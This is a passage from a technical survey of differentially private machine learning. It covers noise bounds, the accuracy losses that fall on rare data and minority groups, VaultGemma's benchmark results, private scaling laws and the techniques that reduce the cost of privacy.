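If every parameter added as much error as the worst case implies, a billion-parameter model trained privately on a million records would be unlikely to learn much. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) argues that the added error depends on how the gradients are spread across directions. If they are large in a few directions and small in all others, the error for convex problems can have a bound that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. The paper also reports that when language models are fine-tuned privately, a few directions account for most of the gradients' size.

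Noise does not increase the loss in directions where the loss is flat. Suppose the loss of a billion-parameter model curves in only 1,000 directions. With σ = 0.614 and a batch of 1,024, the noise in those directions has a length of about 0.02C, compared with 19C in total. Training would then be barely slower than without noise.

Gradients in real networks are less concentrated. Zhang measured gradients without noise and found that the 10% of parameters with the largest gradients accounted for 86.4% of the total squared length. If training updated only those parameters, the noise would be about a third as long, rather than a thousandth. The gradients may be concentrated in fewer directions than this figure suggests, because those directions need not line up with individual parameters.

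Zhang also gives a rule for when it helps to update only some of the parameters. At a single step, freezing the rest helps if the squared length of the gradient it discards is less than the squared length of the noise it avoids. Freezing the bottom 90% of parameters would discard 13.6% of the gradient's squared length and avoid 90% of the noise's, so it would help when the noise is more than about 0.4 times as long as the gradient.

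The developer first has to find out which parameters matter, and doing so from the private data uses some of the privacy budget. Zhang's method uses the first phase of training to score the parameters, summing the squared noisy gradients and subtracting the noise's known contribution. These scores are still noisy, so the method can pick the wrong parameters. It helps most when the scores are reliable and training updates only a small share of the parameters. The method also fixes its choice after the first phase, although the important directions may change as training proceeds.

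### A minimum amount of noise

Larger datasets let developers use smaller sampling rates, but strong privacy still requires some noise. For one pass over shuffled data in M steps, Ertan and van Dijk put the minimum σ at 1/√(2 ln M). Below it, the trade-off curve lies at a distance of at least

κ = (1/√8) × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M))

from the straight line that represents perfect privacy, on which the false positive and false negative rates always add up to 1. For M = 1,000, either σ is at least 0.27 or the distance is at least 0.32, out of a possible maximum of 0.71. At that distance, some membership test has two error rates that add up to at most 0.55.

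The proof uses a simple test in which an attacker who knows everything else about the training run subtracts all of that and gets one number per step, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Without your record, all 1,000 numbers are pure noise, and the largest is rarely above √(2 ln 1,000), or 3.7. Your record raises one of them by 1/σ. If σ is 0.27, the increase is 3.7, so that number exceeds 3.7 about half the time. An attacker who flags your record whenever any number is above 3.7 finds about 55% of members, with a false positive rate of about 10%.

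Even for 5.8 billion records in batches of 256, or about 23 million steps per pass, the minimum noise is still 0.17. Adding only the minimum doesn't make training private, however. For a text dataset with 937 steps per pass, Ertan and van Dijk calculated that the minimum noise gives an ε of at least 22 after one pass and about 250 after 25. A developer who wants an ε of 8 or less needs considerably more noise.

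Ertan and van Dijk also trained models with σ at the minimum for one pass, to see how much this noise reduces accuracy. These are their results for ResNet-18, an image classifier, after 25 passes over shuffled CIFAR-10 data. The length of the noise is calculated from the network's size, about 11 million parameters.

| Batch size | σ | Length of noise | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with both |
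|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 7.6C | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 2.2C | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.4C | 54.5% | 48.3% |

Larger batches reduce the damage from noise, but they mean fewer training steps per pass over the data, which lowers accuracy even without privacy. With batches of 128, accuracy was 40.4% after 10 passes, and 15 more passes added only three percentage points. A text classifier with 136 million parameters lost less accuracy, falling from 91.4% to 82.6% after 25 passes with batches of 128.

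These experiments probably overstate the loss. Ertan and van Dijk chose the learning rate and other optimiser settings for training without noise, then reused them for private training and tuned only C with noise. Noisy gradients often need a lower learning rate, so tuning all the settings for private training would probably give higher accuracy. Ertan and van Dijk note that they were not trying to reach the highest possible accuracy.

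The theorem also limits only σ, whereas accuracy depends more on σ√d/B. A developer with enough data and computing power can make this ratio small by increasing B. Larger batches mean fewer steps per pass, which raises the minimum σ, but far more slowly than B grows. In the table, the minimum rises by about half when the batch becomes 32 times larger. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is well above the minimum, yet its noise has a length of only 0.04C. The minimum is a serious obstacle for developers with small datasets or limited computing power, but it does not rule out accurate private models.

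The theorem also assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who sees every noisy update, knows the size of each batch and the sum of all the other clipped gradients in it, and looks for a record whose gradient has the full length C. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limitation to these assumptions, not to DP-SGD itself, and suggest studying weaker definitions of privacy. An outsider with only the finished model would find the test much harder. But the standard calculation of ε covers the powerful attacker too, so a developer who wants to report a small ε has to add enough noise to protect against that attacker, even if no real attacker has that much information.

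## Which data and groups lose the most accuracy?

Private training reduces accuracy more on some data than on others. Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record, so the model does worst on patterns that appear in only a few records. It can still learn a pattern shared by a thousand records, because their small effects add up.

### A subtype that appears once

Suppose a model sorts photographs into ten classes, and each class contains many subtypes, such as one species of bird photographed from one angle. Nothing in the other photographs hints at the class of a certain subtype, so a model trained without an example of it is right 10% of the time. If the training data contain one example, the definition limits the model's success rate on it to

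e^ε × 10% + δ

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, proved this limit, which is an average over the classes the photograph could have. It holds even if the guarantee protects only the class labels. The second limit on membership tests also applies here and gives 1 − e^(−ε) × (90% − δ), which is lower when ε is large. If the privacy loss comes from Gaussian noise, the full trade-off curve gives a tighter limit still, here with δ = 10⁻⁵:

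| ε | Highest success rate, from ε and δ alone | Highest success rate, from the Gaussian curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 74% | 22% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 65% |

A simple private method shows how quickly the limit loosens as examples accumulate. For each subtype, it counts the photographs with each class label, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the ten counts, and predicts the class with the highest noisy count. One photograph changes one count by 1, so the whole table of counts has a guarantee of ε. At ε = 1 the method does this well:

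| Photographs of the subtype | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26% |
| 5 | 93% |
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% |

With one photograph, the method almost reaches the 27% limit. With a thousand, privacy costs nothing.

### The long tail

Feldman argues that rare subtypes together matter for accuracy because natural data contains so many of them. Image and text datasets typically have a few very common subtypes and a great many rare ones, a pattern called a long tail. In a dataset of N examples, some subtypes therefore appear exactly once. Learning the label of such an example helps with future examples of its subtype if that subtype makes up about 1/N of all data, but is nearly useless if the subtype is far rarer. One example isn't enough to tell which case applies, so a model needs to fit both kinds to come close to the best possible accuracy.

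Feldman calculated how much the error increases when a model doesn't fit examples that are the only ones from their subtype. The calculation assumes 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subtypes, where the second most common subtype is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subtype. With ten classes, the best possible model has an error of about 15%, and a model that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

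The same calculation predicts that small or varied groups lose more. These are Feldman's figures for ten classes and a model that can get a lone example right at most 60% of the time, which is the limit at an ε of about 1.8:

| Group | Error of the best possible model | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 subtypes, 50,000 examples | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 subtypes, 10,000 examples | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
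| 25,000 subtypes, 50,000 examples | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

These figures depend on an idealised model of the data. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* describes a later proof that accurate models must memorise lone examples, but says it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

Feldman and Zhang (*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, 2020) tested the argument on image classifiers trained without privacy. They measured how much more often a model labels an example correctly if the example was in its training data. Leaving out one example at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 to 4,000 models per dataset on random 70% subsets and, for each example, compared the models trained on it with those that weren't. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, the difference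 was at least 30 percentage points for about 32% of the examples. Removing these examples lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing equally many random ones lowered it by 2.6.

In a more direct test, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which one memorised training image raised the accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Without the training images in these pairs, accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%. Some of the benefit is an artefact of how people collected the data, because the strongest pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. But over 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these showed different scenes that looked alike. MNIST, a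 set of handwritten digits that vary little and have many examples per class, had only 35 pairs.

### Minority groups

The first evidence that DP-SGD widens gaps between groups came from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. They cut the number of 8s in MNIST from 5,851 to 500, left about 6,000 images of each other digit, and trained a small network with ε = 6.23 and δ = 10⁻⁶. They compared the 8s with the 2s, which the network rarely confuses with them:

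| Training | Accuracy on 8 | Accuracy on 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Without clipping or noise | 97% | 99% |
| With both | 77% | 98% |

Clipping alone or noise alone left the accuracy on 8s at 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. After 60 passes, their average gradient still had a length of about 110, compared with 11 for the common digits, but clipping cut every gradient to a length of at most 1, so the few 8s could not outweigh the noise.

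Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar effects in other tasks. A gender classifier trained on 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned faces lost more accuracy on the darker-skinned ones. A classifier of positive and negative tweets lost more on tweets in African-American English, which made up 1,000 of its 61,000 examples. Group size was not the only factor, since the private model did well on reptiles, a fairly small class in a set of nature photographs.

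Later work confirmed that a group's size alone is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses. In *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), accuracy on an unbalanced version of MNIST fell by 7 percentage points for the common digits and 68 for the rare one, but on two datasets of personal records the minority did not always lose more. The paper suggests that the complexity of each group's data also matters. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), by Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, found that private training at ε = 5 lowered overall accuracy on all six datasets tested but widened the accuracy gap between groups on only four. The choice of measure also mattered, since on a dataset for predicting income the gap widened in accuracy but not in AUC.

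The strongest evidence that private training need not widen accuracy gaps between groups comes from medical images. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, trained a network on public photographs and then fine-tuned it privately, at ε = 8, on chest X-rays. They compared the AUC for groups defined by age, sex and race with the AUC for all patients. Averaged over 20 runs, the gaps were about as large as without privacy. The difference between the private and non-private gaps varied more for small groups but was centred on zero. They conclude that wider gaps are not intrinsic to private models, but caution that a group may need some minimum size. The result covers only AUC, and the private model's overall AUC was within two points of the non-private one, so there was little loss that could fall unevenly on different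 groups.

Groups with low accuracy also tend to have weaker privacy. If a record's gradients are small, removing it changes little, and its own ε can be far below the stated ε. Records that are hard to fit keep producing large gradients, so their ε tends to be higher. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) calculated a separate ε for each record in CIFAR-10 and found that the average ε for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, was 44.2% higher than for automobiles, the class with the highest.

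### Remedies for uneven losses

Some remedies change how training clips gradients, because clipping bias hurts unusual records most. The 2020 paper on unbalanced MNIST proposes a separate clipping norm for each group, which requires knowing each record's group. DPSGD-Global-Adapt scales down all gradients by the same factor, so that the long ones keep their relative weight and the sum keeps its direction. Demelius and colleagues found that it narrowed the accuracy gap on only two of their six datasets. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) adds a minimum clipping norm to adaptive clipping. This prevents the norm from shrinking along with the gradients of the examples the model already fits well, which would suppress the gradients of minority classes.

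Better training settings can narrow the accuracy gap. An earlier study concluded that private training need not widen gaps if developers tune the settings for the private model instead of reusing those of an ordinary one. Demelius and colleagues confirmed this only in part. Private training had widened the gap on four datasets. Tuning narrowed it on two of them, and on one of those two it removed the widening.

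Feldman suggests giving a larger ε to the groups that lose the most, if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra risk. But people in those groups may want a smaller ε. Tian and colleagues give the example of patients with a stigmatised disease, who may demand a smaller ε than healthy people do. If training meets this demand through separate clipping norms or sampling rates, the model learns less about the disease and works poorly for later patients. This can happen even if both groups are the same size. For example, if their average gradients point 120° apart and the healthy group's clipping norm is three times as large, the combined step moves the parameters in a direction that raises the patients' loss.

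Scaling up the patients' gradients would break their privacy guarantee, and discarding healthy people's data would waste the privacy budget those people allow. Tian and colleagues propose an algorithm, INO-SGD, that instead reduces the weight of the less important gradients in each batch. This gives the harder and more private data more influence while still meeting each person's guarantee.

### Facts that few documents state

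For a language model, a rare subtype can be a fact that only a few documents mention. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, tested how private training affects such facts. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, with 512 tokens as the privacy unit. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J's original training data were collected. The model then wrote an article for each title. An automated system called FactScore split the text into single claims and checked each one against the real article. Ramesh and colleagues ran the same test on VaultGemma, whose entire training was private, and on comparable models:

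| Model | Correct claims, AI articles | Correct claims, science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| VaultGemma, ε = 2 | 43.2% | 39.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (2019), no privacy | 27.7% | 39.1% |

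On AI topics, private fine-tuning gave little or none of the improvement that ordinary fine-tuning did. The differences are small, and the one at ε = 16 on AI articles is not statistically significant, but human ratings show the same pattern. In a sample of articles where both models had scored at least 50%, the source supported 54% of the non-private model's claims and 32% of those from the model with ε = 16. VaultGemma did no better on science than GPT-2 XL, whose training data predate the articles. The private GPT-J models often had a lower average loss on the science articles than the non-private one, so a model can have a low average loss and still be missing facts.

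Ramesh and colleagues found that the private models spread their probability over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong names and dates more likely. They also tested how often a fact must recur by training GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional places. Without privacy, GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 training passes. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below, GPT-2 did not learn even the facts that appeared that often. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency and a fixed clipping norm, so the exact thresholds probably won't hold for other models.

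If only one training sequence states a fact, the guarantee limits how well a model can learn it. At VaultGemma's ε of 2, training on that sequence could raise the probability of a right answer from 1% to at most about 7.4%. The guarantee does not force a false answer instead, because the model could learn from many other examples to say that it does not know. Ramesh and colleagues expect such training to reduce the problem but not remove it, though they did not test it.

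### Which losses are unavoidable?

No private method can exceed the accuracy limit for a single record, but that limit depends on how accurately the model could guess without the record. If training on public data let a model guess the class of the rare subtype correctly 60% of the time instead of 10%, the limit at ε = 1 would rise from 27% to 85%. This may partly explain the good results on X-rays. The privacy guarantee does not cover the public data, however.

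The limit explains much less when a group has hundreds of records. At ε = 1, noisy counts were enough to learn a subtype almost perfectly from ten photographs. DP-SGD reached only 77% accuracy on a digit with 500 images at ε = 6.23, and at ε = 13, GPT-2 failed to learn facts that it processed 900 times. The definition of differential privacy doesn't require either failure. The counting method has an easier task, because the photographs are already sorted into subtypes, whereas DP-SGD has to learn to recognise them from noisy gradients. Some of DP-SGD's extra accuracy loss may be unavoidable, since Bassily and colleagues proved that every private algorithm loses accuracy on certain problems with many parameters.

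*Differential Privacy and Fairness in Decisions and Learning Tasks* (2022), a survey, reports that PATE produced smaller accuracy gaps between groups than DP-SGD under similar privacy guarantees. PATE trains many models on separate parts of the data and uses only their noisy votes to label examples for a final model.

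## How large is the loss in practice, and what reduces it?

Private training may lower a model's accuracy by only a percentage point or two, or it may prevent the model from learning most of what it otherwise could. The loss is usually small when developers first train the model on public data and use the private data only to adapt it, but it is large when they train from scratch on a small dataset.

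### Image classification

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, so random guessing is 10% accurate. Without differential privacy, an ordinary network trained only on these photographs reaches about 95%, and the best classifiers, first trained on much larger collections, exceed 99%.

Private networks started far behind. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, found that at moderate ε they did worse than a linear model working from handcrafted features, which are measurements of an image that researchers design in advance. Then De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, showed that large standard networks could do much better. These are their median accuracies over five runs, with δ = 10⁻⁵:

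| ε | Trained only on CIFAR-10 | Trained on ImageNet first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| 2 | 65.9% | 95.4% |
| 4 | 73.5% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% |

The previous best accuracy near ε = 8 without other data was 71.7%. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, trace the improvement to a sequence of techniques that together raised accuracy on held-out photographs from 50.8% to 79.7%. De and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using averages over the whole batch, which makes it impossible to limit the effect of one image, while group normalisation does a similar rescaling within each image. They also used larger batches, standardised the weights in each layer, and took a running average of the parameters as the final model. The averaging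 does not weaken the privacy guarantee because it is post-processing.

De and colleagues also averaged the gradients from several cropped or flipped copies of each image before clipping. The image still counts only once towards ε, but using 16 copies requires computing 16 gradients. They also tuned their settings thoroughly on the same data and did not include the privacy loss from this search in ε.

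Progress on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 has since been slow. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, list a best accuracy of 82.5% without other data, about a point above the earlier result. The gain was larger at ε = 1, where Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially Private Image Classification by Learning Priors from Random Processes*, reached 72.3% by first training on images generated by a random process, which contain nobody's data. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, the best accuracy at ε = 8 without other data rose from 32.4% to 39.2%.

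Small improvements are hard to trust because the added noise makes accuracy vary between runs. Bao and Bindschaedler retested 11 techniques whose inventors had reported record results. All 11 worked in their original settings, but only 7 fully delivered the claimed improvement on other datasets or networks. The claims for some of the other four had rested on a single run. Repeating runs is slow because, according to Bao and Bindschaedler, a pass over the data takes 10 to 30 times as long in private training as in ordinary training.

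*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher accuracies on CIFAR-10 without other data: 83.0% at ε = 1 and 88.2% at ε = 4. Its guarantee is weaker because it protects the images but treats the labels as public, so the figures are not comparable with those for DP-SGD.

The guarantee may also have a gap. Rao and colleagues randomise the network's output probabilities for each image, compute the loss from the randomised values, and then work backwards through the network to get the gradient. This last step uses the image again, apparently without clipping or noise, so the post-processing rule does not cover it. In a single-layer network, for example, the gradient from one image consists of multiples of that image, whatever the randomised output was.

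### VaultGemma

Google trained *VaultGemma*, a one-billion-parameter language model, on the same 13-trillion-token mixture as Gemma 2. Google released the model in September 2025 and described it as the largest open language model trained from scratch with differential privacy.

No larger privately trained model seems to have appeared since. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026), Sinha, one of VaultGemma's developers, still presented VaultGemma as the proof that private training works at production scale, and turned to fine-tuning existing models privately. Other developers are working on private fine-tuning too. For instance, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies it to a large pretrained model that completes programmers' code.

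Google used most of VaultGemma's computing power for large batches. It cut the training text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, because shorter sequences need less computing, which allows more of them in each batch. An average batch held about 518,000 sequences, so 2,048 chips needed 64 rounds of computing for each training step. Because of the short sequences, the finished model can take in only 1,024 tokens at once.

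VaultGemma, with about 1 billion parameters, is very small for the amount of computation used to train it. It processed about 53 trillion tokens over 100,000 steps, or 53,000 per parameter, whereas a common rule for ordinary training is about 20 per parameter. A standard estimate of the arithmetic operations, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives about 3 × 10²³. Under the 20-token rule, that much computation would suit an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters. Comparing VaultGemma with ordinary models of its own size therefore leaves out a large part of the accuracy lost to privacy.

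Even that comparison shows a large loss. Google tested VaultGemma against Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and GPT-2, an ordinary model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma (ε = 2) | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25% | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
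| SocialIQA (social situations) | 33% | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions on a passage) | 50% | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| ARC, easy set (school science) | 25% | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| ARC, challenge set | 25% | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
| TriviaQA (factual questions, no options) | near 0% | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* compares the model's usefulness to that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Even against GPT-2, VaultGemma has mixed results. It answers more factual questions correctly but does worse on HellaSwag, PIQA and the harder science questions, where it barely beats guessing. The tie on BoolQ means little, because always answering "yes" would also score about 62%.

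VaultGemma differs from Gemma 3 in more than privacy, because it uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. Ramesh and colleagues therefore added a comparison with Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters. When the models wrote articles on randomly chosen Wikipedia topics, 28.7% of Gemma 2 2B's claims were correct, compared with 26.6% for Gemma 3 1B, 22.0% for VaultGemma and 17.6% for GPT-2. No published comparison holds both the data and the model size fixed, so the exact loss due to privacy is unknown.

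### Scaling laws for private training

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training, which lets developers plan a large run from many small ones. Google planned VaultGemma using scaling laws that McKenna and colleagues had worked out for private training.

McKenna and colleagues trained versions of BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They ran each size without noise and at 18 noise-batch ratios, with up to three learning rates, and recorded the loss every 100 steps for up to 128,000 steps. They then smoothed the results so that the loss never rose with more steps or fell with more noise. To predict longer runs they fitted the curve

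loss = E + A/T^α

where T is the number of steps, E is the loss that training approaches in the long run, and A and α describe how quickly it gets there. For model sizes and noise levels between those they had tested, they interpolated.

None of these runs was tied to a particular ε or dataset size. To plan a new run, a developer chooses an ε, a number of records and a number of arithmetic operations, then lists the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use exactly that many operations. For each combination, a privacy accountant calculates the noise-batch ratio needed, and the fitted function gives the loss. The developer picks the combination with the lowest loss.

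The best private models are much smaller than ordinary ones. With 10²² training operations, the best size is about 100 million parameters with privacy, compared with about 10 billion without it. The private model would process about 17 trillion tokens, which would mean more than 300 passes through a dataset of 100 million 512-token sequences.

With 100 million records and ε = 1, extra computing stops lowering the loss at 10²⁰ operations, and the best model size hardly grows beyond that. Only more records or a larger ε would move that point.

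Raising ε improves accuracy less than the size of the increase suggests, because the noise falls slowly. When Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, a noise multiplier σ of 1 gave an ε of 6, and a σ of 0.1 gave an ε of 1,311. Weakening the guarantee about 200-fold thus cut the noise only tenfold. This helps explain why even at ε = 1,000 the best training set-up is closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for non-private training. Without privacy, the best number of training tokens per parameter stays near 20 at any scale. For ε between 1 and 10, it is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 and rises with the amount of computing.

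A poorly chosen set-up can waste most of the computing. McKenna and colleagues compared three plausible set-ups at 10¹⁹ operations and 10 million records. One of them, a 335-million-parameter model with batches of about 1,300, was close to what the ordinary scaling laws recommend, but it did very badly at most values of ε. The best set-up from the private scaling laws matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computing, and was more than 100 times as efficient as the 335-million-parameter model. Many other combinations came within 1% of the lowest loss, and they suggest choosing the one with the smallest model because it takes less computing to run.

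These laws were fitted to models that fill in blanks in 512-token sequences, using batches of 1,024 to simulate much larger ones. Google refitted them for VaultGemma and accurately predicted its final loss. This is good evidence that the method also works for models that predict the next token, though it comes from only one run. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. A model trained without differential privacy on about two billion examples could have 20 billion parameters.

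### Larger batches and more data

Doubling the batch size nearly halves the noise-batch ratio at first, but the benefit fades once the batch reaches roughly N√(ε/T), where N is the number of records and T the number of steps. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and 2,000 steps, this is about 3,000 images. For VaultGemma it is around 50 million sequences, about 100 times its actual batch. With enough computing power for larger batches, Google could have reduced the ratio much further using the same data and ε.

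Larger batches also mean fewer steps unless training makes more passes over the data. De and colleagues found that larger batches improve accuracy but need more passes above a certain size. Mokhtari and colleagues raised the batch size from 1,024 to 4,096 while keeping training at 20 passes. This helped in 80% of their experiments on CheXpert, a set of 224,316 chest X-rays, though often by less than a point. It mostly hurt results on EyePACS, a set of 35,126 photographs of retinas, where the number of steps fell from about 690 to 170.

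More private data improves accuracy a great deal, but it is often the hardest thing to get. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that private networks that learn their own features need about ten times as much private data to outperform models that use handcrafted features. A developer who collects more records also has to use larger batches, because increasing either one alone brings diminishing returns.

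### Better features and public pretraining

A developer can use handcrafted features to represent edges and textures instead of using privacy budget to learn them. In the experiments of Tramèr and Boneh, models with handcrafted features did better than models that learned their own, even though they had more trainable parameters and so noise vectors with a larger norm. They also learned faster when trained without noise at low learning rates, which matters because the privacy budget limits the number of training steps.

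Rescaling the features can also help a lot. When Mokhtari and colleagues trained a small network on handcrafted features at ε = 3, subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its spread raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 55.2% to 68.3%. The averages and spreads come from the private data, so the researchers had to add noise to them and count this step towards ε.

Public pretraining does much more. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, pretraining on ImageNet raised the accuracy of De and colleagues' networks from 56.8% to 94.7%. On ImageNet itself, they started from a network trained on JFT-4B, a Google collection of billions of images, and fine-tuned it privately:

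| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| From scratch, ε = 8 | 32.4% |
| After public pretraining, ε = 0.5 | 83.8% |
| After public pretraining, ε = 1 | 84.4% |
| After public pretraining, ε = 8 | 86.7% |
| After public pretraining, no privacy | 88.5% |

Differentially private training reduced the pretrained network's accuracy by 1.8 points at ε = 8 and 4.7 points at ε = 0.5. The network already recognises most of what appears in the photographs, so it has much less to learn from the private data.

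These gains depend on how closely the public data resemble the private data. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet both show everyday objects, while the datasets that most need protection often look quite different. Mokhtari and colleagues therefore ran the same kind of test on the retina photographs, measuring AUC, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Method | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained from scratch | 55.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
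| Handcrafted features with a small network | 63.7% | 67.4% | 69.3% |
| Network pretrained on ImageNet, all layers fine-tuned | 69.3% | 80.8% | 83.6% |

Pretraining still helped greatly, but the results are much worse than on CIFAR-10. The loss from privacy looks small at ε = 8, at under three points. But that is compared with the ordinary network in the last row, which is a weak baseline because the best published result without privacy is 95.1%. On the chest X-rays at ε = 1, a linear model did better with handcrafted features than with features from public pretraining, which were better only at larger ε. Several of the techniques that worked for De and colleagues, including using multiple copies of each image, also helped on the X-rays but not on the retinal images.

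Public pretraining does more to preserve a language model's general abilities during private training than to help it learn new facts. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning did not noticeably disturb what GPT-J had learned in pretraining, but the model picked up few new facts about AI. Pretraining did make facts easier to learn. A pretrained GPT-2 learned frequently repeated invented facts at ε = 30, while one that started from random parameters learned none of them.

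With public pretraining, the privacy guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. *VaultGemma* therefore argues for private training from scratch, because a model may have memorised personal information during pretraining, and private fine-tuning does not erase it. The pretraining data may also not have been truly public.

Private fine-tuning of language models also needs a lot of memory. The fast methods for finding the length of each example's gradient use memory that grows with the square of the sequence length, until the sequence is longer than the model's layers are wide. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the gradient's length instead. They multiply the gradient, arranged as a table of numbers, by a list of random +1s and −1s, which a computer can do without building the whole table. On average, the squared length of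 the result equals the squared length of the gradient. Since an estimate can be too low, some clipped gradients end up longer than C, and the privacy calculation has to allow for this. They report that the noise needed is close to that for exact clipping. In their tests of Llama 3.2 1B on long texts, the method was as accurate as the standard one and used significantly less memory and computing.

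### Correlated noise

Noise that partly cancels earlier noise can reduce the error without more data or a larger ε, but it takes memory, and using more memory does not always help. *Beyond Square Roots* (2026) gives results for a standard image network on CIFAR-10 in five settings, averaged over three runs. One scheme has a memory parameter of either 4 or 64, which controls how many earlier steps' noise it uses. In the least accurate setting, the smaller memory gave 49.2% accuracy and the larger one 44.4%. In the most accurate setting, the figures were 64.9% and 66.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

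For a billion-parameter model, storing 4 lists of past noise takes about 16 gigabytes and storing 64 takes about 256. The smaller setting was also the safer choice in these tests.

### Cheaper tuning

Private training is sensitive to the learning rate, and finding a good one usually takes many runs. For VaultGemma's scaling law, Google trained with seven learning rates for every combination of model size and noise level, then fitted a parabola to the losses to find the best rate. Tuning at full size would take far more compute.

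Wang, Bu and Zhang propose tuning the learning rate on a small model and carrying it over to a large one. Methods for doing this in ordinary training fail when there is privacy noise, because a layer four times as wide receives about twice as much noise relative to the gradient. They therefore train the narrow model with about twice the noise, adjust each layer's share of the clipping norm, and convert the best learning rate with a formula that depends on the layer widths.

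One test of transferring learning rates from a small model to a large one used GPT-2 models with 76 million and 788 million parameters, trained with ε = 2 to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time. The same learning rates did best at both sizes. A trial on the small model needed 90% fewer operations, although the time fell only from about 30 minutes to 11. Across the experiments, transferred learning rates did as well as or better than individually tuned ones.

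The stated ε = 2 covers training the large model but not the search on the small one. A developer has to run the search on public data or add its privacy loss, which Wang, Bu and Zhang calculate to be small, to the total. The method handles changes in width and batch size but not in depth, because noise builds up from layer to layer. It also assumes that the noise is much larger than the gradient. At batch sizes like VaultGemma's the opposite is true, and the rules for clipping without noise apply instead.

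## What else must be known to judge a stated epsilon?

To interpret a stated ε, readers also need to know what counts as one record, which data and training runs the guarantee covers, and how large δ is. A guarantee with ε = 2 might cover one page of a person's writing or everything they wrote, and it might leave out most of the data that shaped the model.

### What counts as one record

Language-model developers often use a sequence, a stretch of text of fixed length, as the privacy unit. *VaultGemma* describes sequences of 1,024 tokens, made by packing short documents together and splitting long ones. One sequence can therefore contain text by several unrelated people, and one long article can take up many sequences.

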